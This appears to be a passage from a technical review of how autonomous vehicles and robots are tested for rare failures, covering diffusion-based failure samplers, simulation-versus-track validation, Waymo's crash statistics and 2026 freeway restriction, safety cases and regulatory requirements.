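Diffusion models can also miss whole failure regions. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes training one model on vehicles approaching a junction from four directions. Collisions with vehicles from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model missed collisions with vehicles from the other three directions. Training a separate model for each direction solved the problem, but this required knowing the four directions in advance.

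*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests DiFS on a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. Another vehicle cut in front of the lorry, and the sampler added errors to its measured position. There were no collisions in 2,000 plain runs. After 1,000 training runs, DiFS produced nine collisions in 300 runs, four of which the lorry could not have avoided even with full braking. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in almost 95% of its runs, but it used far less likely errors, and its failures tended to follow a single pattern.

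The 2,000 plain runs already limit the lorry's failure probability to about 0.15%, so the team cannot read the nine collisions as a 3% failure rate. To turn the collisions into an estimate, the team would need to weight each run, which requires the exact probability that the diffusion model generates it. This is difficult to calculate, so such samplers are more useful for finding varied failures than for estimating their probability.

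Two papers from 2026 address the weights. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* steers a model towards inputs with high danger scores and proves that this is an exact form of importance sampling. It also proves that steering makes failures more frequent only if failures score higher than other runs, so this method, too, fails when the score is misleading.

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and Williams, 2026) presents a method that guides a population of weighted samples towards a rare event, producing both examples of the event and an estimate of its probability. On a diffusion model that imitates a climate simulator, the method accurately estimated probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, between 9 and 1,413 times faster than plain sampling. It requires a formula that describes the event in terms of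 the model's output. A collision caused by closed braking software has no such formula, so the result does not apply directly to testing cars.

### Testing the assumed distribution

All of these methods estimate the failure probability under p, the assumed distribution of disturbances. For rare failures, a small error in p can matter far more than the sampling error. Suppose the engineers estimated the standard deviation of the distance error from 200 measurements. The true value could then easily be 10% higher or lower:

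| True standard deviation, relative to the estimate | Probability of hitting the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 in a million |
| 1.0 | 1 in a million |
| 1.1 | 7.9 in a million |

The highest figure is about 120 times the lowest, while the simulations had a relative error of only 10%. Reducing the relative error from the sensor estimate to 10% as well would take about 28,000 measurements. Even then, the engineers would be assuming the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution out to 4.75 standard deviations, where they would have almost no data.

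Assuming that errors are independent at every time step, as Akella and colleagues did for their robots, can affect the estimated failure probability even more. Suppose a car fails if its average measurement error over 100 time steps exceeds one standard deviation. The probability of failure is less than one in 10²³ if the errors are independent, but 16% if a badly mounted sensor has the same error throughout each run.

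A tester can check how much the answer depends on p without repeating the simulations:

1. List the assumptions in p, such as spreads, correlations and the shape of the tails, with the data behind each.
2. For each assumption, choose alternatives that fit the data about as well.
3. Recalculate the estimate from the same runs, using the weights p′(x)/q(x), where p′ is the alternative distribution.
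4. If the effective sample size drops sharply, or p′ makes very different disturbances likely, train a new sampler for p′ and run new simulations.
5. Report the full range of estimates along with the sampling error.

Another approach is to choose p as a worst case. Warner and colleagues set the noise in the lorry's sensors at the maximum that a specification would allow, and argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. This avoids the need to measure the sensors, but it assumes that smaller errors are never more dangerous than larger ones.

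O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability estimate is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, but note that the sampler can still find dangerous situations when the model is inaccurate. If the range of estimates includes the highest acceptable failure probability, more simulations will not show whether the car is safe enough, so the team has to collect better data on the disturbances that most influence the estimate.

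## Checking simulation against reality and deciding on deployment

Better data on the disturbances cannot correct a simulator that computes the wrong trajectory from them. If the simulated brakes are too strong or the simulated pedestrian is too easy to detect, the estimated failure probability can be precise and still wrong. To find such errors, a team has to run some of the same tests on the real machine.

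### Replaying simulated tests on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a self-driving car on a test track in Concord, California. The car, a Lincoln MKZ, ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. It turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Three numbers define a test: the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The requirement is

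always (distance > 2.5),

in metres between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian.

The team scanned the track to build a virtual copy and simulated 1,294 random tests, of which 2% violated the requirement. They chose seven tests for the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
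| Fail | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Pass, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Pass, far from failures | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track result therefore matched the simulated one in 62.5% of runs for simulated failures and 93.3% of runs for simulated passes. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. If simulated and real results were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But there were few runs, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 24% to 91% for failures and 68% to almost 100% for passes. These calculations treat the runs as independent, although many of them repeat the same test.

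Although 93.3% of simulated passes were safe on the track, the simulator could still miss most real failures, because nearly all simulated tests pass. If 1,000 random tests were run, 20 would fail in simulation and 980 would pass. If the track results held for the whole test space, about 13 of the 20 and 65 of the 980 would be unsafe on the track, so the simulator would miss five out of six real failures. It probably misses a smaller share than this, since two thirds of the track runs of simulated passes came from tests chosen for being close to failures. To be 95% confident that the simulator misses fewer real failures than it finds, a team would need to run about 230 randomly chosen simulated passes on the track, with no unsafe runs. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up the equipment, and another half-day for about 25 runs.

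Results also varied between track runs of the same test. In five runs of one test, the smallest distance to the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, compared with 4.8 metres in simulation. In another test, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation, but the car came within 1.94 metres in one of three track runs. A team that replays each test only once can easily miss a failure that occurs in a third of runs.

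The scores did not rank the failures by severity. The run that hit the dummy scored −0.44, while a run that missed it scored −0.92. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre but its side is only 0.95 metres away, so a pedestrian standing untouched beside the car can be closer to its centre than one hit by the bumper. Measuring the distance between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian would avoid this.

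### Finding the source of a mismatch

When a track run differs from its simulation, either the simulator is wrong or the team did not reproduce the test exactly. On this track, a person had to start the dummy when a timer ran out. To separate the two explanations, Fremont and colleagues measured what had happened on the track and simulated that instead. They did this for four runs, with five identical simulations of each.

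They compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing. A mismatch of one metre or one second counts as 1. The distance between the real run and its simulations averaged between 5.1 and 10.9, depending on the run. The distance among the five simulations averaged between 1.1 and 3.7. The simulator itself has no randomness, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

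These gaps are too large for the safe-radius guarantee. If the car can be five metres from where the simulator puts it, it can also be five metres closer to the pedestrian, so only a simulated score above 5 would ensure a safe run. The highest simulated score among the seven tests was 3.45. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, which gives the engineers a specific mismatch to fix. The simulator may have caused it by modelling a slight uphill slope incorrectly.

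The cause of a failure matters as well as whether one occurred. From the track recordings, the team attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, typically because Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking them. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision occurred after Apollo's perception failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The team diagnosed only the track runs, so a simulated failure and its replay may have had different causes, in which case fixing the fault found in simulation would not fix the real one.

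Learned simulators, which generate scenes with a neural network, need the same paired runs. Before those runs, the team also needs to check that the simulator produced the requested scene. In the main experiment by Cui and colleagues, the scene appeared in full for only 84% of requests. Retraining such a simulator can change scenes that used to match reality, so the team should repeat the paired runs after each update.

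### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Paired runs can also correct a simulated failure rate. Let S be 1 if a test fails in simulation and 0 if it passes, and let Y be the same for the real machine. A team simulates N random tests and runs n further random tests both ways. The combined estimate is

P_fail ≈ (average of S over the N tests) + (average of Y − S over the n pairs).

The second term corrects the simulator's error. The estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is, as long as all the tests come from the operating distribution. Its standard error is

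√(Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n),

where Var is the variance.

Suppose a robot fails in 10% of real runs and 10% of simulated ones, and the two results disagree in 4% of paired runs, equally often in each direction. With 100 real runs alone, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Adding 100,000 simulated runs reduces it to 2 points, which would otherwise take 225 real runs. But if simulated failures were unrelated to real ones, the standard error would rise to 4.2 points, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator. To avoid this problem, the team can multiply S by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms, choosing a weight near zero if the paired results are only weakly correlated.

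The method does little for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, 100 pairs will almost certainly contain no disagreement, and the estimate will equal the simulator's. Those 100 pairs would be consistent with disagreement in up to 3% of runs, which is 30,000 times the estimated failure rate. Comparing scores instead of verdicts, as in the measurement of the Segway simulator's error, uses more of the information in each pair. The track runs of Fremont and colleagues don't suit this formula, because the team chose the tests based on their simulated results.

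### Scoring recorded runs for a regulator

In Sakano and colleagues' ROVER method, a regulator scores recorded runs against each STL rule and gives the designer three summary figures per rule: overall performance, the worst score and the average score of the failing runs. The designer uses these figures to change the training rewards and retrains the controller, which the regulator then scores in the same way.

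The table shows the share of runs that met each rule before and after one round of this process. The first three rules are for the racing game, and the rest are for a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| After leaving the track, return within 60 time steps | 8% | 99% |
| After starting a sharp turn, don't accelerate until it levels out | 87% | 95% |
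| Don't keep turning sharply | 9% | 36% |
| Reach the goal within 800 time steps | 18% | 54% |
| Don't linger near an obstacle | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report 43.8, apparently because the caption for the sharp-turn rule lists a gain of 53 points, although the gain calculated from its figures is 27.

The study cannot show how much of the gain came from the regulator's feedback, because the first TurtleBot controller was under-trained and the second had a few hundred extra training episodes as well as new rewards. A fair comparison would need a third controller with the extra training but the old rewards. Even after retraining, the robot broke the sharp-turn rule in 64% of runs.

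The summary figures can also mislead. One of ROVER's suggested decision rules recommends no action if all three figures are near zero. For sharp turns before retraining, 91% of runs failed, yet the figures were −0.01, −0.03 and −0.01, only because the turning rates were small numbers. The regulators asked for improvement anyway, but applying the decision rule literally would have let the robot pass. For the rule about leaving the track, every failing run scored −19 both before and after retraining, so the score did not show how serious a violation was.

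The team also ran both controllers on a real TurtleBot3, at half speed in a smaller area. The retrained robot took a smoother path, though it turned more often than in simulation. The abstract describes a 27% improvement on the real robot, but that figure matches the simulated gain. The account of the real experiment gives no number of runs or pass rate.

### What road miles can settle

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone. It applies the zero-failure bound to miles instead of test runs. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, 100 cars driving day and night would need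 more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the fleet size is arbitrary because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. The objection is fair for cars already on sale, but Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could demonstrate before release.

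Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost the shorter distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 human drivers would have had in the same areas. It had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had. Three is a small count, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

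The human figure for injury crashes includes an adjustment for the 32% that drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by insurers, covers about 50 million earlier miles and finds a similar reduction of 81%. The researchers kept only the 22% of reported crashes that they judged a human driver would have told the police about. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because federal rules required companies to report crashes but not mileage.

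This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to compare fatality rates. The evidence also doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo has driven much less, or regular snow.

Another difficulty is that the software keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT quoted by Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, cautions that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies to this type of concern that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research and that recent miles make up most of the total. The zero-failure formula shows how much a single new version could demonstrate by itself:

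| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one, for 95% confidence of a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could gather evidence about injury crashes within days of an update, and about serious injuries within weeks. A version would probably be obsolete before the fleet had gathered enough evidence about deaths. All of this evidence arrives after release, when the public has already been exposed to the risk.

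### The freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV called the driverless freeway service an imminent hazard because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions.

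Waymo then paused all driverless freeway rides, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City services continued. Waymo told Sataua that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The restriction is consistent with the crash record, which covers different roads and doesn't count a car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone. Such a car still violates a requirement like "always outside an active construction zone", which a regulator can check on a recording without waiting for someone to get hurt. We can't tell from these incidents alone whether Waymo had simulated such closures, or whether a simulator would have predicted the incidents.

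A fix needs tests of its own. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of freeway closures, Waymo would need 299 independent closures without an entry, drawn from the range of layouts on real freeways. Three cars at the same closure are closer to one test than to three, because they all encounter the same cones and signs. Millions of ordinary miles would add to this evidence only when the cars encountered closures.

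### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Take the car that must stop at a stop sign, and suppose a proof shows that it always does so under four conditions: the measured distance is within three metres of the truth, the brakes achieve at least 5 m/s², the software decides every tenth of a second, and the car detects the sign while it can still stop. The other evidence then has specific jobs:

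- Searches in simulation look for a run in which all four conditions hold and the car still fails. Such a run would expose an error in the model behind the proof. An unsuccessful search adds no number to the calculation.
- Random tests limit how often each condition fails. With 2,995 clean tests for each, every condition has a failure probability of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence.
- Paired runs show whether the simulated part of those tests applies to the real car.
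- Monitors on the road record when a condition fails after release, so the team can check its earlier limits.

If the team tests the four conditions separately, their failure limits and chances of error add up. The car then fails to stop in at most 0.4% of approaches, but confidence in that limit falls to 80%. To keep it at 95%, the team needs 4,380 clean tests for each condition. If every test checks all four conditions at once, 2,995 clean tests are enough for a limit of 0.1% on the whole set. Teams often have to add the limits and chances of error because they test brakes on a wet track and detection on recorded images.

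Waymo similarly judges each new software release against acceptance criteria in its safety case before deployment, and uses the crash record after deployment to check whether that process works.

### What the rules ask for

California's rules, adopted in April 2026, require a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

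These distances are far too short to demonstrate safety. Even 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Most of the argument for safety therefore has to come from the safety case. The rules also require companies to report mileage, system failures and hard braking, which should make comparisons like the IIHS study easier in California. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, its speed, or where and in what weather it drives, without banning it.

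Under the European Union's regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer that uses simulated tests to get approval for a fully automated vehicle must show that the simulation is credible, which includes comparing it with physical tests.

Aviation authorities have long accepted DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software that requires more evidence when a failure would have more serious consequences. Developers must trace requirements to code and tests. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some tests. This approach suits hand-written braking logic but not a trained pedestrian detector. The detector runs the same multiplications for every image, so a few tests can execute all of its code, and no line of that code corresponds to the requirement to detect a pedestrian.

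### Questions for a reviewer

1. Which versions of the software and the simulator produced each result, and what has changed since?
2. What is the exact requirement, with its units and time limits, and which hand-labelled trajectories did the team use to check the formula?
3. Which situations does the test space exclude, and what keeps the machine out of them in operation?
4. If the report says "verified", does it mean a proof or a set of passed tests? For a proof, what are the starting states and assumptions?
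5. For each "if … then" rule, in how many runs did the condition come true?
6. Which runs did the team draw at random, and which did a search program choose?
7. Did random testing or a second search method find a failure that the main method missed?
8. Who decided that certain failures were unrealistic or unavoidable, and did they set the rules before seeing the results?
9. How many earlier versions did the team try on the same tests before one passed?
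10. What data support the assumed distribution of disturbances, and how far does the failure probability move under other distributions that fit the data?
11. How many randomly chosen simulated passes did the team repeat on the real machine, how often, and how many failed?
12. Which events on the road would lead the operator to restrict or withdraw the machine, and would its monitors detect them if nobody was hurt?
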